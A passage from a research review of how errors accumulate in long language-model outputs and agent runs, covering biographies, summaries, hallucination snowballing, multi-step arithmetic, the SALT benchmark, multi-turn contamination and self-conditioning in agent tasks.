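The drift also started early. In 37% of the biographies, the best dividing point fell within the first tenth of the claims, and fewer than 7% had ten supported claims before the first unsupported one. For the rugby player Steve Cummins, the model got one fact right and then made up a career for him. Biographies of rare subjects tended to either go wrong after a few correct facts or mix right and wrong claims throughout. When the claims are mixed throughout, the model has little reliable knowledge to use up, so we wouldn't expect accuracy to fall much as the text goes on.

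This may help explain why Vazhentsev and colleagues found no systematic rise in errors toward the end of answers. They studied claims that Llama 3.1 8B generated about subjects Wikipedia doesn't cover, and grouped the answers into short (up to six claims), medium (seven to twelve), and longer. They had too few long answers for statistically significant comparisons. The decline in GPT-4o's biographies would also be hard to see in a text of six claims.

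About a fifth of the claims, such as "He rose to international fame", were removed because they didn't make sense on their own. If such claims are more common late in an answer, removing them could hide a decline in accuracy.

In factual writing too, the number of errors can rise while the error rate barely changes. Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Large, two of the models that Tu and colleagues tested, had nearly the same share of supported claims at every position. Their number of unsupported claims still rose markedly, probably because later sentences contained more claims. The rising count is therefore not evidence that errors compound.

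*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tracks cumulative precision, the precision of all claims up to a given point in an answer. It stayed high throughout normal answers to open-ended questions, but in answers with false key information it started low and rose as more claims followed. A long answer can therefore score well even if its most important claim is wrong.

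Fiction is a useful comparison because a writer who invents the facts can't run out of them. If factual writing becomes less accurate because the writer runs out of facts, we would expect contradictions in fiction to grow linearly with length, as they did in *Lost in Stories*. However, the correlation with length was 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and only 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A longer story also has more earlier statements to contradict, so a constant density of errors is a better result than it seems.

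### Errors at the end of summaries

The accuracy of a summary can fall toward the end even though the model is given the source document. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) divided summaries into fifths and had a model score from 0 to 1 how well the source supported each claim. In Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries of Wikipedia text, the average score fell from about 0.75 in the first fifth to 0.62 in the last. Mistral 7B was an exception, with scores that mostly stayed level or rose slightly after the first fifth.

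The end of a summary is not inherently harder to get right than the rest. In a comparison using news articles, support for human-written summaries dipped in the middle and recovered toward the end, while support for Llama's summaries fell below 0.6.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the model increasingly draws on its own text instead of the source. They measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Llama gave the final sentence of its summary nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle sentence, while Mistral gave all three about equal attention. This fits the different results for the two models, but a correlation across two models is weak evidence.

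Summarizing the source in separate chunks and then merging the results raised the score for the last fifth from 0.64 to 0.75. This method shortens the context and keeps a mistake in one chunk's summary from affecting the others while the model writes them, so shorter context, less error propagation, or both could explain the improvement.

These results don't contradict the stable career sections in GPT-4o's biographies, because Yang and colleagues tested a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on summaries of up to 2,000 words with up to 8,000 tokens of source text. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan and colleagues (2025) found that summaries became less faithful as the input grew, but only up to a certain length. Beyond that length, they became more faithful again as the model focused on the end of the input.

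### When the model can look things up

To test whether models become less accurate because they run out of facts, Tu and colleagues added relevant Wikipedia passages to the context of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models made far fewer unsupported claims overall, but they still made more of them later in the text. Biographies by PerplexityAI, which searches the web, also became less accurate toward the end.

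Tu and colleagues think propagation is the likely reason, but a model can also run out of retrieved material. A short article about a minor politician may support ten claims but not forty. The number of unsupported claims may also rise just because later sentences contain more claims. For retrieval, Tu and colleagues report only this number, not the proportion of claims that are unsupported.

A small experiment in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) fits this idea. The researchers supplied retrieved text with 50 questions and asked for an answer in one short sentence, an ordinary answer, or a detailed one with supporting facts. GPT-5.1 judged how faithful each answer was to the supplied text, and longer answers scored lower. The correlation was strongest, at −0.56, for SQuAD v2, a set of questions about single paragraphs. It was about −0.25 for each of two sets of questions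 that draw on several documents, and neither result was statistically significant. A single paragraph supports fewer claims, so a detailed answer is more likely to go beyond it. But true details that the model adds from memory also lower the faithfulness score.

Looking up facts helps only if the model handles the results well. Spataru and colleagues let Llama 2 70B query a separate question-answering system as it wrote biographies. One query per biography left precision at about 44%. Unlimited queries raised it to 54%, but the biographies became less than half as long, and other methods had higher precision at a similar length. The model made many unnecessary queries and couldn't handle wrong answers. Agents in 2026 use tools far more competently, so this result probably has little bearing on them.

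No one appears to have published a repeat of the full set of GPT-4o experiments on a 2026 model, with or without search. Newer models make fewer errors in biographies, and the accurate opening may now extend well past the first hundred words. A useful replication would use much longer texts and falsify facts that affect more of the text than a birthday does.

### Stopping early

If accuracy falls with length, the simplest remedy is to write less. Spataru and colleagues compared several ways to decide when Llama 2 70B should stop. The ideal stopping point in the table is chosen using the correct label for every claim, so no working system could match it. The "end marker" is the token a model produces to end its text.

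| Method | Claims per biography | Precision | Supported claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 43.9 | 44.6% | 100% |
| Stop at the ideal point | 10.0 | 81.7% | 41.8% |
| Stop when the end marker is among the five likeliest tokens | 14.5 | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| Stop when consistency drops | 13.4 | 67.6% | 46.3% |
| Choose the most consistent sentences, and stop when consistency drops | 17.1 | 67.2% | 53.7% |

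The consistency method has the model write three more versions of the biography and checks whether each sentence resembles something in them. Invented details tend to vary more between versions than facts the model has learned well. The last method also generates five candidates for each sentence and keeps the most consistent one. Choosing sentences this way without stopping early raised precision to 53.3% with little loss of length. Both consistency methods take at least ten times as much computation as watching for the end marker.

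Even the ideal stopping point, which removed 92% of the unsupported claims, also removed 58% of the supported ones. If a false claim does c times as much harm as a true claim does good, another claim is worth including only if its chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). Only about a third of Llama's claims after the ideal stopping point were supported, so stopping there was worthwhile if a false claim did more than half as much harm as a true one did good.

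When a model is more accurate, stopping early removes more true claims and fewer false ones. Cutting GPT-4o's biographies from 500 words to 100 would remove roughly 88% of the false claims but also 79% of the true ones. About 89% of the removed claims would be true, so the cut makes sense only if a false claim does at least eight times as much harm as a true one does good. That may hold for medical advice, but probably not for background reading.

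Asking for breadth instead of depth can reduce errors without shortening the answer. Splitting the same number of words between two topics removed about a sixth of GPT-4o's errors, but left less detail on each topic.

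## When one wrong statement leads to another

How much an early mistake affects later text depends mainly on how much of that text relies on it. A false date in the first sentence hardly affected the rest of GPT-4o's biographies, but one wrong digit in a long multiplication can make the whole result wrong. In this section, a step is one claim or, in calculations and similar tasks, one unit of output such as a number.

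An error can spread through logical dependence, when the model works out a later statement from an earlier one. If it starts with the wrong birth year for an actor, for example, it can subtract correctly and still get the actor's age wrong. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, therefore treats reusing an earlier error as a different fault from making an invalid inference.

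A model may also invent facts to justify an answer it has already given. And errors in the context may make new errors more likely even if the later text doesn't depend on them. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) suggests one mechanism. Language models learn which pieces of text tend to go together, and repeating a wrong answer in the context strengthens the association with that answer.

### Justifying a wrong answer

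In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied false justifications in ChatGPT and GPT-4. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. Within each set, the right answer was always the same, so a wrong answer would lead to an easily checked false claim.

| Question | Right answer | False claim after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | Yes | A factorization that doesn't work |
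| Did a senator from this state attend this college? | No | A senator who doesn't fit |
| Do these 12 flights connect two cities? | No | A flight that isn't on the list |

GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. When Zhang and colleagues asked in a new session whether 13 was a factor of 9677, it correctly answered no. When questioned this way, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Llama 2 70B, added in the 2024 version of the paper, rejected 94%. The right answer to these follow-up questions was always "no", so a tendency to answer "no" may have raised all three figures.

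The models made so many mistakes because they answered before working through the problem. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 96% of GPT-4's answers and 98% of ChatGPT's. Zhang and colleagues argue that problems like testing whether a number is prime take more successive steps than a model can carry out while producing one token, so the model has to guess. The guess then stays in its context while it writes the explanation. GPT-4 got only 16.6% of the questions right, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing, so it must have leaned toward the wrong answer.

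Once a model has called a prime number composite, no true factorization can support that claim. The model has to either withdraw the answer, which GPT-4 occasionally did, or make up a false factorization. The experiment is good evidence that a wrong answer can lead a model to make a false claim it would otherwise have rejected. But it involves only one wrong answer and a short justification, so it doesn't show that errors keep multiplying over a long text.

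Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt removed most of the wrong answers. Both models then answered every senator question correctly and got at most 10% of the prime questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim of this kind. The prompt worked much less well on questions that combined three problems, which both models got wrong more than half the time.

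Today's reasoning models work through a problem before answering, without any special prompt, so they have much less need to guess in the first token. The original failures would probably be rare in these models, though nobody appears to have published a rerun of the questions on them. Errors can still spread within the reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes "flaw repetition", in which a model keeps repeating the same incorrect argument. This survey also reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more. But Yu and colleagues, who reviewed 58 sources on this question, found no matched comparison in which a change that improved reasoning also made a model less factual.

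### Errors in a calculation

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) studied logical dependence by drawing calculations as graphs. Each value is a point, with arrows coming from the values used to compute it. If a model calculates 7 × 49 step by step and gets 7 × 9 wrong, the arrows from that product lead to the later values that depend on it.

| Operation | Correct value | Model's value | Type of error |
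|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 9 | 63 | 72 | Local |
| Last digit | 3 | 2 | Propagation |
| Carry | 6 | 7 | Propagation |
| 7 × 4 | 28 | 28 | None |
| Add the carry to 28 | 34 | 35 | Propagation |
| Join the digits | 343 | 352 | Propagation |

Dziri and colleagues call an error local when the model computes a step wrongly from correct inputs. A propagation error occurs when the model computes a step correctly from wrong inputs. They call it a restoration error when a wrong computation happens to produce the right value.

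"Faith and Fate" tested models on three tasks: multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing two adjacent numbers. On multiplication of two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT was right 55% of the time and GPT-4 59%. Further training on about 1.8 million multiplications made the older GPT-3 nearly perfect on the problem sizes it had trained on, but it failed on larger ones. Writing out the intermediate steps didn't solve this. Nearly all values were correct in the first steps of the calculation, but almost none were correct in the steps that depended on the longest chains of earlier results.

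Propagation errors usually outnumbered local errors, which Dziri and colleagues take as a sign that models can do single steps but not combine them. But in the example above, one slip produces four propagation errors even though the model does everything else correctly. So propagation errors can be numerous even when the rate of new mistakes stays flat.

A model can also reach a right answer despite errors in its working. When the trained model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of its correct final answers had at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized some of the answers.

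They also prove that accuracy must fall exponentially if a task repeats the same operation many times. Let sₙ be the chance of being right after n operations, ε the chance of a new error and c the highest chance of getting back to the right value after one. Then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c) × sₙ₋₁ + c

This is the same equation as for the chain that can recover, so the limit on accuracy is c / (c + ε) rather than zero. Dziri and colleagues assume that a model returns to the right value only by luck, so c, the chance of recovery, is tiny. With ε = 3% and c = 0.1%, accuracy can't stay above about 3% in the long run, compared with 89% for the earlier chain, which had a 25% chance of recovery.

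Later models do far better when they reason first. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested multiplication with different amounts of reasoning and counted an answer as right if its first 15 significant digits were correct.

| Model | Little or no reasoning | Maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% |
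| DeepSeek v3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% |

These scores alone don't show whether reasoning prevents mistakes or helps models fix them. Models have also improved without written reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that most of the models it tested solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications this way, but models still can't solve five-digit problems without writing out their reasoning. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that the total number of digits multiplied by the number of non-zero digits still strongly predicts accuracy. The limit that Dziri and colleagues found has moved to larger problems, and an agent that can run a program can avoid it altogether.

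### Tasks with one exact answer

The best evidence on errors that spread without any logical link comes from SALT, the benchmark that includes the DNA translation task. Amit and colleagues use a program to generate each problem and its only correct answer, so nobody has to judge whether a unit is right. The main results cover 1,748 problems, whose correct answers contain about 55,000 units in total.

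| Task | Unit | Does the right answer depend on earlier units? |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a DNA sequence | Letter | No |
| Multiply two matrices | Matrix entry | No |
| Kronecker product (every entry of one matrix times every entry of another) | Matrix entry | No |
| List all words of one kind in a text, in order | Word | No |
| Predict what a program will output | Part of the output | Usually not |
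| Deduce which logical variables are true | Variable and its value | Sometimes |

Amit and colleagues tested over 50 models, ranging from half-billion-parameter models to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Average precision was 68% on program outputs, about 40% on logic and 38% on DNA, even though the DNA rule is trivial. Models were more accurate early in their answers than late. When 15% of the units so far were wrong, the next one was right about half the time.

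Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain this last result, so something must change as the answer goes on. If errors had no effect on one another, an answer that had been 85% right so far should stay roughly 85% right.

Logical dependence can't be the main explanation either, since it plays little part in five of the six tasks. The drop in accuracy associated with past mistakes was largest on Kronecker products, where every entry is independent of the others, and smaller than usual on program outputs.

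Reasoning models were more accurate overall but no more resilient to their own earlier mistakes. This seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, where reasoning protected Qwen3 models from planted errors, but those models could reason again before every new total. In SALT, a model typically reasons first and then writes the whole answer, so it may have no chance to check between units.

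### One skipped letter

SALT matches units by position, comparing the tenth unit of the answer with the tenth unit of the solution. If a model leaves out one letter of a DNA sequence, every later letter ends up one place too early and usually counts as wrong.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of skipping each letter but translates the rest correctly. After a skip, its letters match the solution only by chance, about a quarter of the time.

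| Position in the sequence | No skip so far | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 93% |
| 50 | 61% | 70% |
| 100 | 37% | 52% |

In this example, the model makes mistakes at a constant rate of one per 100 letters, yet its measured accuracy falls by nearly half. Any answer with 15% of its letters wrong must already contain a skip, so the next letter has only a 25% chance of counting as right. A mixture of skips and ordinary mistakes could easily produce the 50% that Amit and colleagues observed.

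They examined this problem in an appendix by realigning the answers with an algorithm that allows gaps. Precision rose, most noticeably in the logic task, so such shifts do happen. They kept the strict matching because a correct number in the wrong row of a matrix is often as bad as a wrong number. That is a fair way to score an answer, but a measure of accumulation should count a skipped letter as one mistake, not fifty. The comparison covers only overall precision, so it is unclear how much of the decline along the answer would remain after realignment.

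Realignment also overstates how well DNA sequences match. DNA has only four letters, so an alignment with gaps can match about 65% of the letters in two long random sequences. The decline with position and the 50% figure are therefore weak evidence that errors cause further errors.

### Editing the earlier letters

The prefix interventions on the DNA task are more convincing. Amit and colleagues replaced letters one for one, so the edit itself didn't shift the position of other letters. They compared about 46,000 edited versions with 4,900 original attempts.

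| Edit | Average change in the chance that the next letter is right |
|---|---|
| Fix wrong letters anywhere in the output | +8.3 points |
| Corrupt right letters anywhere in the output | −21.4 points |
| Fix wrong letters among the last ten | +2.5 points |
| Corrupt right letters among the last ten | −16.4 points |

The figures for the whole output adjust for changes to the last ten letters, and the other way around.

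Going from entirely wrong to entirely right raises the chance that the next letter is correct by about 37 points for the whole output and 19 points for the last ten letters, which is the twofold difference described earlier. But each recent mistake matters more than each early one, because the whole output usually contains far more than ten letters. If it contains 50, correcting one early letter adds about 0.7 points, while correcting one of the last ten adds about 2.6.

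Models may use their recent output to track their position in the input. A model that has just written TACG can look for ATGC in the input and continue from there. Random letters in the output would remove this cue, and the model might then translate the wrong part of the sequence. If so, some of the harm is specific to copying tasks and wouldn't occur in an essay.

Length has a large separate effect on accuracy in this task, which mostly levels off by about 67 letters. Even if all the earlier letters are right, the estimated chance of getting the next one right falls from 92% at the start to about 23% in the longest outputs, compared with a fall from 25% to 2% if all of them are wrong.

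Amit and colleagues point out that they didn't vary length experimentally, so their finding about length is a statistical association. They also spread their planted errors at random, while natural errors differ in kind and location. The interventions cover only DNA translation, which average models do badly.

### Why biographies and calculations differ

Dziri and colleagues' graphs also work for claims. Here are a few claims from an actor's biography, followed by a task in which a model keeps a running total:

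```
actor → birth year → age at first film
actor → nationality
actor → film → director of the film

start → total 1 → total 2 → total 3 → … → total 60
```

Most claims in the biography depend only on who the actor is, while every value in the running total depends on all the earlier ones. Suppose both texts have 60 claims, the model has a 1% chance of making a new mistake at each, and mistakes never cancel out. For simplicity, suppose also that no claim in the biography depends on another.

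| | Biography | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Expected new mistakes | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Expected wrong claims | 0.6 | 15.2 |
| Chance that every claim is right | 55% | 55% |

The model is equally reliable in both cases, but the running total contains 25 times as many wrong claims.

These graphs cover only logical dependence, but the DNA experiment shows that an error can make later output less accurate without it. A similar effect could exist in biographies but be too small for the test that falsified GPT-4o's first sentences to detect reliably. If one false claim among 50 had the same effect as one wrong letter early in the DNA output, it would lower the accuracy of later claims by only about 0.7 points.

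Wrong claims tend to appear next to each other in ordinary prose. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this in Qwen3 models. In the smallest, about 80% of claims that followed an unsupported claim were also unsupported, compared with 74% of those that followed a supported one, a ratio of 1.08. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were about 50% and 29%, a ratio of 1.71.

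Chakrabarti concludes that mistakes snowball faster in bigger models, and controls for difficult topics by leaving out answers that were entirely right or entirely wrong. This control is only partial, because wrong claims can also appear side by side when a model runs out of facts or when one mistake is split into several claims. The ratio was above 2 in GPT-4o's biographies, yet falsifying the first sentence had no visible effect on the rest.

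The paper's broader claim that bigger models are less reliable depends on measuring decline relative to each model's starting share of unsupported claims. In biographies by the largest Qwen3 model tested, that share rose from 14% at the start to about 45% at the end, which counts as a 230% increase. The smallest model's share started at 97%, so it had almost no room to rise. Overall, evidence supported 65% of the largest model's claims and 9% of the smallest model's.

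Chakrabarti also used a stronger model's probabilities to steer word choice once the two models disagreed strongly. This removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. The reduction doesn't isolate the effect of earlier errors, because the stronger model's influence could prevent new errors whatever their cause.

### Errors carried into later turns

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) studied errors in three-turn conversations about law, research papers, medicine and programming. A second language model read each answer and wrote the next question. Outside programming, the tested model had to cite a source for its claims, and an automatic judge looked up the source and checked whether it supported the claims.

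Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in the first answer appeared again in later ones. Error rates also rose from turn to turn in the three subjects that required citations. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own mistakes. The repeated references are direct evidence of that, but most wrong references did not reappear.

In programming, error rates fell over the conversation, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the questions becoming narrower. For example, a user might first ask for a whole program and then for a fix to one function. Narrower questions could also explain why error rates rose in other domains. A narrower legal question may call for a more obscure case, which models are more likely to get wrong. To tell whether the rise comes from narrower questions or from earlier errors, researchers would have to ask the same later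 questions after a corrected first answer.

Reasoning reduced errors in some models. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 25.7% at high effort, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 45% at every effort level tested. Stronger models have since replaced both.

*PHRBench* (2026) adds either a true or a false statement to the context of 460 questions on chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. Neither statement gives away the answer. Across 18 models, accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower on average with the false statement. GPT-5.2 fell from 61.6% to 44.7%, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B fell only from 31.2% to 29.5%. Larger models in the same family often lost more accuracy, perhaps because they make more use of the context. They also corrected the false statement more often, but corrections that led to the right answer were still fairly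 rare.

The comparison is not with a question asked on its own, so part of the gap may come from true statements helping. The researchers also supplied the false statements, and a model might treat its own earlier claims differently. According to *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026), the underlying difficulty is that the mechanisms keeping a model faithful to a retrieved document also make it accept a false one. A model that distrusted everything in its context would avoid this problem but be of little use for summarizing a report.

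False premises can also make a model ignore better evidence. In *MM-Snowball* (2026), a conversation about an image introduces an object that isn't in it. Later questions refer to the object only as "it" and then ask for causes or comparisons. Models tend to follow the conversation instead of the image and give explanations that would make sense if the object existed.

However, models don't always stick to their first mistake. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) found that models often contradict themselves after a wrong first answer. Asked to name a satirical musical by Kyle Jarrow, one model answered *The Book of Mormon*, mentioned the correct show a few turns later, and then went back to its original answer.

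An error can also become harder to spot as later text builds on it. *The Hallucination Snowball* planted 346 false figures in a financial analysis that four agents carried out in sequence. The agents used the figures in calculations, then turned the results into prose and finally into approved conclusions. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the errors at the first stage but only 50.9% at the last. Once a false revenue figure has become a phrase like "strong growth", the reader no longer has a number to check against the company's accounts.

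## How an agent's own mistakes affect its next steps

When an agent's action fails, the action and the error message usually stay in its context while it decides what to do next. Seeing them may help the agent avoid repeating the mistake, but it may also make another mistake more likely, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. In this section, a step is one turn, in which the model receives a message or a tool's output and responds with an answer or an action.

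### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues designed their running-total task to rule out failures caused by missing knowledge or bad planning. The prompt contains every number the model needs, in a dictionary that pairs 100 five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99, and the word in each turn determines which number to add.

Here are three turns using numbers from the paper's dictionary, with an invented mistake in the second turn.

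| Turn | Word | Number | Correct total | Model's total | Correct update? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adult | 84 | 84 | 84 | Yes |
| 2 | brain | −45 | 39 | 49 | No |
| 3 | alone | 46 | 85 | 95 | Yes |

The total in turn 3 is wrong, but the update is right (49 + 46 = 95). The model's turn accuracy, the share of correct updates, is two out of three. Self-conditioning would show up as a fall in turn accuracy.

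The researchers told Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn, but turn accuracy fell as the conversation went on. The models stayed almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only add two numbers, so neither operation alone explains the drop. They got slowly worse when they kept a running total of numbers given to them directly, and did worse still when they also had to look the numbers up.

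### Separating length from mistakes

Turn accuracy could fall because the context gets longer or because it fills up with mistakes. In a normal conversation, both happen at once. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by planting histories that had the same number of turns and differed only in the share of wrong totals.

As an invented example, suppose a model is 99% accurate on the first turn. At turn 100, it is 90% accurate if all the earlier totals are right and 60% accurate if half of them are wrong. In the second case, length accounts for nine points of the decline and the earlier mistakes for the other 30. The real models showed both effects.

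Larger models stayed much more accurate as the number of turns grew. Three models with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier totals were correct, but they still became less accurate as the share of wrong totals rose.

The researchers suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets models learn from examples in a prompt. A model that continues patterns well will also continue a pattern of mistakes. A history full of wrong totals may even suggest that the task is something other than simple addition. Real mistakes are probably less random than planted ones, so the effect could be larger or smaller in ordinary use.

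### When reasoning helps

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer had stable accuracy at turn 100, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models more toward solving the task than continuing the text. The software also removed their old reasoning from the context, so they worked on each turn without it.

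The models' reasoning reportedly didn't refer back to earlier answers. This is hard to reconcile with the scoring rule, because a model that ignored all the earlier totals would have to add up 100 numbers again, and even a correct sum would not equal the planted total plus the new number. Perhaps the models ignored everything except the latest total.

Gemma3 models made more mistakes when their history contained errors, even with worked calculations in that history. Simply asking a model to reason is therefore not enough to prevent this effect. Asking models to check the previous total before each update helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled the context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

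Reasoning also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add in a single turn. The table gives the longest task that each model got right at least 80% of the time.

| Model (2025) | Numbers added in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, without reasoning | No more than 6 |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They also provide little evidence about self-conditioning, because in a single turn the model has no earlier answers in its history.

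Reasoning protects models less well on harder problems. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each before writing their own. They chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. The table shows accuracy on 13 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

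| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

Qwen3-32B lost over 20 points when its context contained a wrong solution to the same problem, although wrong totals in the addition task did not affect the reasoning Qwen3 models. This is probably because a model can follow the approach in a wrong solution, whereas an earlier total doesn't show how to do the next addition.

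Evidence for this comes from the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Each attempt can be drawn as a tree of operations, and two attempts are more similar when fewer changes are needed to turn one tree into the other. Attempts made after seeing a wrong draft were more similar to that draft than attempts made without it, even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong.

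GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost only a few points, which could be partly chance because the test had so few problems. The drafts came from a small group of open models, so for most of the models tested, the experiment measures the effect of another model's mistakes.

### Failed actions in a household simulation

The running-total task has only one possible next action at each step and no external environment. To find out whether self-conditioning matters in more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, and judged that this had happened in about 48% of failures in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (questions that require tools). But an agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't come up with a better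 action, and reading failed runs can't distinguish this from self-conditioning.

In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) tested by intervention whether an agent's mistakes affect its next steps. They first measured how much of each history in ordinary ALFWorld runs by Qwen3-8B consisted of failed actions and their error messages. The agent completed 40.1% of tasks when the history contained none, and 6.7% when they made up at least 40% of its text. On its own, this correlation is weak evidence that mistakes cause later failures, because harder tasks produce more errors and are also less likely to be completed.

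They then stopped runs a quarter of the way or halfway through and continued each one in several versions. In one version, they inserted one to three failed actions, with error messages, that had no effect on the simulated house. In another, they inserted the same number of neutral turns with the same amount of text. The house and the number of actions the agent had left were the same in every version.

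| Turns inserted | Point in the run | Change from failed turns | Change from neutral turns | Extra harm from failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quarter | −4.7 points | −0.9 | 3.8 |
| 2 | Quarter | −5.7 | −3.8 | 1.9 |
| 3 | Quarter | −8.2 | −5.6 | 2.6 |
| 1 | Half | −4.3 | −2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | Half | −6.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | Half | −8.8 | −5.9 | 2.9 |

Failed turns lowered the success rate in every case, and by more than neutral turns did. But added length alone accounted for at least half of the harm from failed turns in five of the six comparisons, and for about two-thirds when there were three turns. The harm from neutral turns grew as more were added, while the extra harm from failures stayed between about two and four points. The content of three failures was not clearly more harmful than the content of one, though we would expect it to be if the effects of failures compounded.

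The researchers repeated the interventions at the quarter point three times, with nearly identical results. They used the same tasks each time, so this agreement doesn't show that the results would be the same on other tasks. They also ran the interventions only on Qwen3-8B, a small model that completes about 31% of ALFWorld tasks. In ordinary runs, a failed action also uses up one of the agent's 20 turns, an effect this experiment deliberately excludes.

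Deleting the latest failure from the history raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting the latest two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. The second gain comes from a different set of runs, which already had at least two failures. Many of these agents may have been stuck in a loop that the deletion broke. Deletion also shortens the context, which probably explains some of the gain.

Wang and colleagues also compared runs with and without errors for a range of models. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.1 completed 80.5% of tasks when it made no errors and 33.3% when it made at least one. The researchers present this comparison as only correlational. Errors and failure go together in stronger models too, but the comparison doesn't show that the errors in the context caused the failure. Two rows of the table look doubtful because the success rates with and without errors add up to exactly 100%, as shares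 of a total would.

As a remedy, the researchers trained agents with a reward for the share of their tool calls that worked as well as for completing the task. For Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, this raised success from 31.2% to 41.2% compared with rewarding completion alone, and cut the share of text taken up by failures from 8.7% to 2.8%. An agent that makes fewer invalid calls also wastes fewer turns, so having fewer failures in its context may explain only part of the gain.

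### Leaving the usual path

An agent can go wrong without any error message, for example by using a tool that works but doesn't help. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, studied this in Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each tried 108 tasks three times, with tools such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. For each task, Lee defined the usual tools as those that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. How closely a run followed the usual path was the overlap

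number of tools in both sets / number of tools in either set

In one task, the usual tools were those for fetching a data file, writing a new file and declaring the task finished. An agent that used the first two and also opened a web page, but never declared the task finished, would score 2/4, or 0.5.

Lee found that after an agent called an unusual tool, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too, compared with a baseline of 18.1%. Lee compared calls within the same run, so the increase isn't simply because some runs used more unusual tools throughout.

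The chance of an unusual call rises from 18% after a usual call to 41% after an unusual one, but unusual calls need not keep becoming more common. If only the previous call matters, one unusual call raises the risk by 22.7 percentage points at the next call, 5.2 points at the one after (0.227²) and 1.2 points at the third. The share of unusual calls would level off at 0.181 / (1 − 0.227), or about 23%, and most agents would return to the usual tools within a few calls.

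To argue that deviations cause failure, Lee used 515 cases in which the same model both succeeded and failed at the same task. Neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain the different outcomes. The runs differ because the model samples each token at random. Successful runs had an average overlap 0.06 higher than failed ones, which corresponds to a chance of success about 5.3 percentage points higher.

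This reading assumes that nothing else about a run affects both its path and its outcome. Lee found that the first tool an agent chose didn't predict success, and that successful and failed runs were about equally close to the usual path through the first half of the run. These findings make it less likely that the runs differed from the start, but Lee acknowledges that they can't rule out a hidden cause that arises later.

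Failure may also lower the overlap, rather than low overlap causing failure. In one failed run, the agent opened a web page instead of the data file, made another 32 unusual calls and never wrote the required file. The missing call to the writing tool lowers the run's overlap score, but not writing the file is also how the run failed. Most of the gap in overlap between successful and failed runs appeared in the last quarter of the run, when agents would normally take such final steps.

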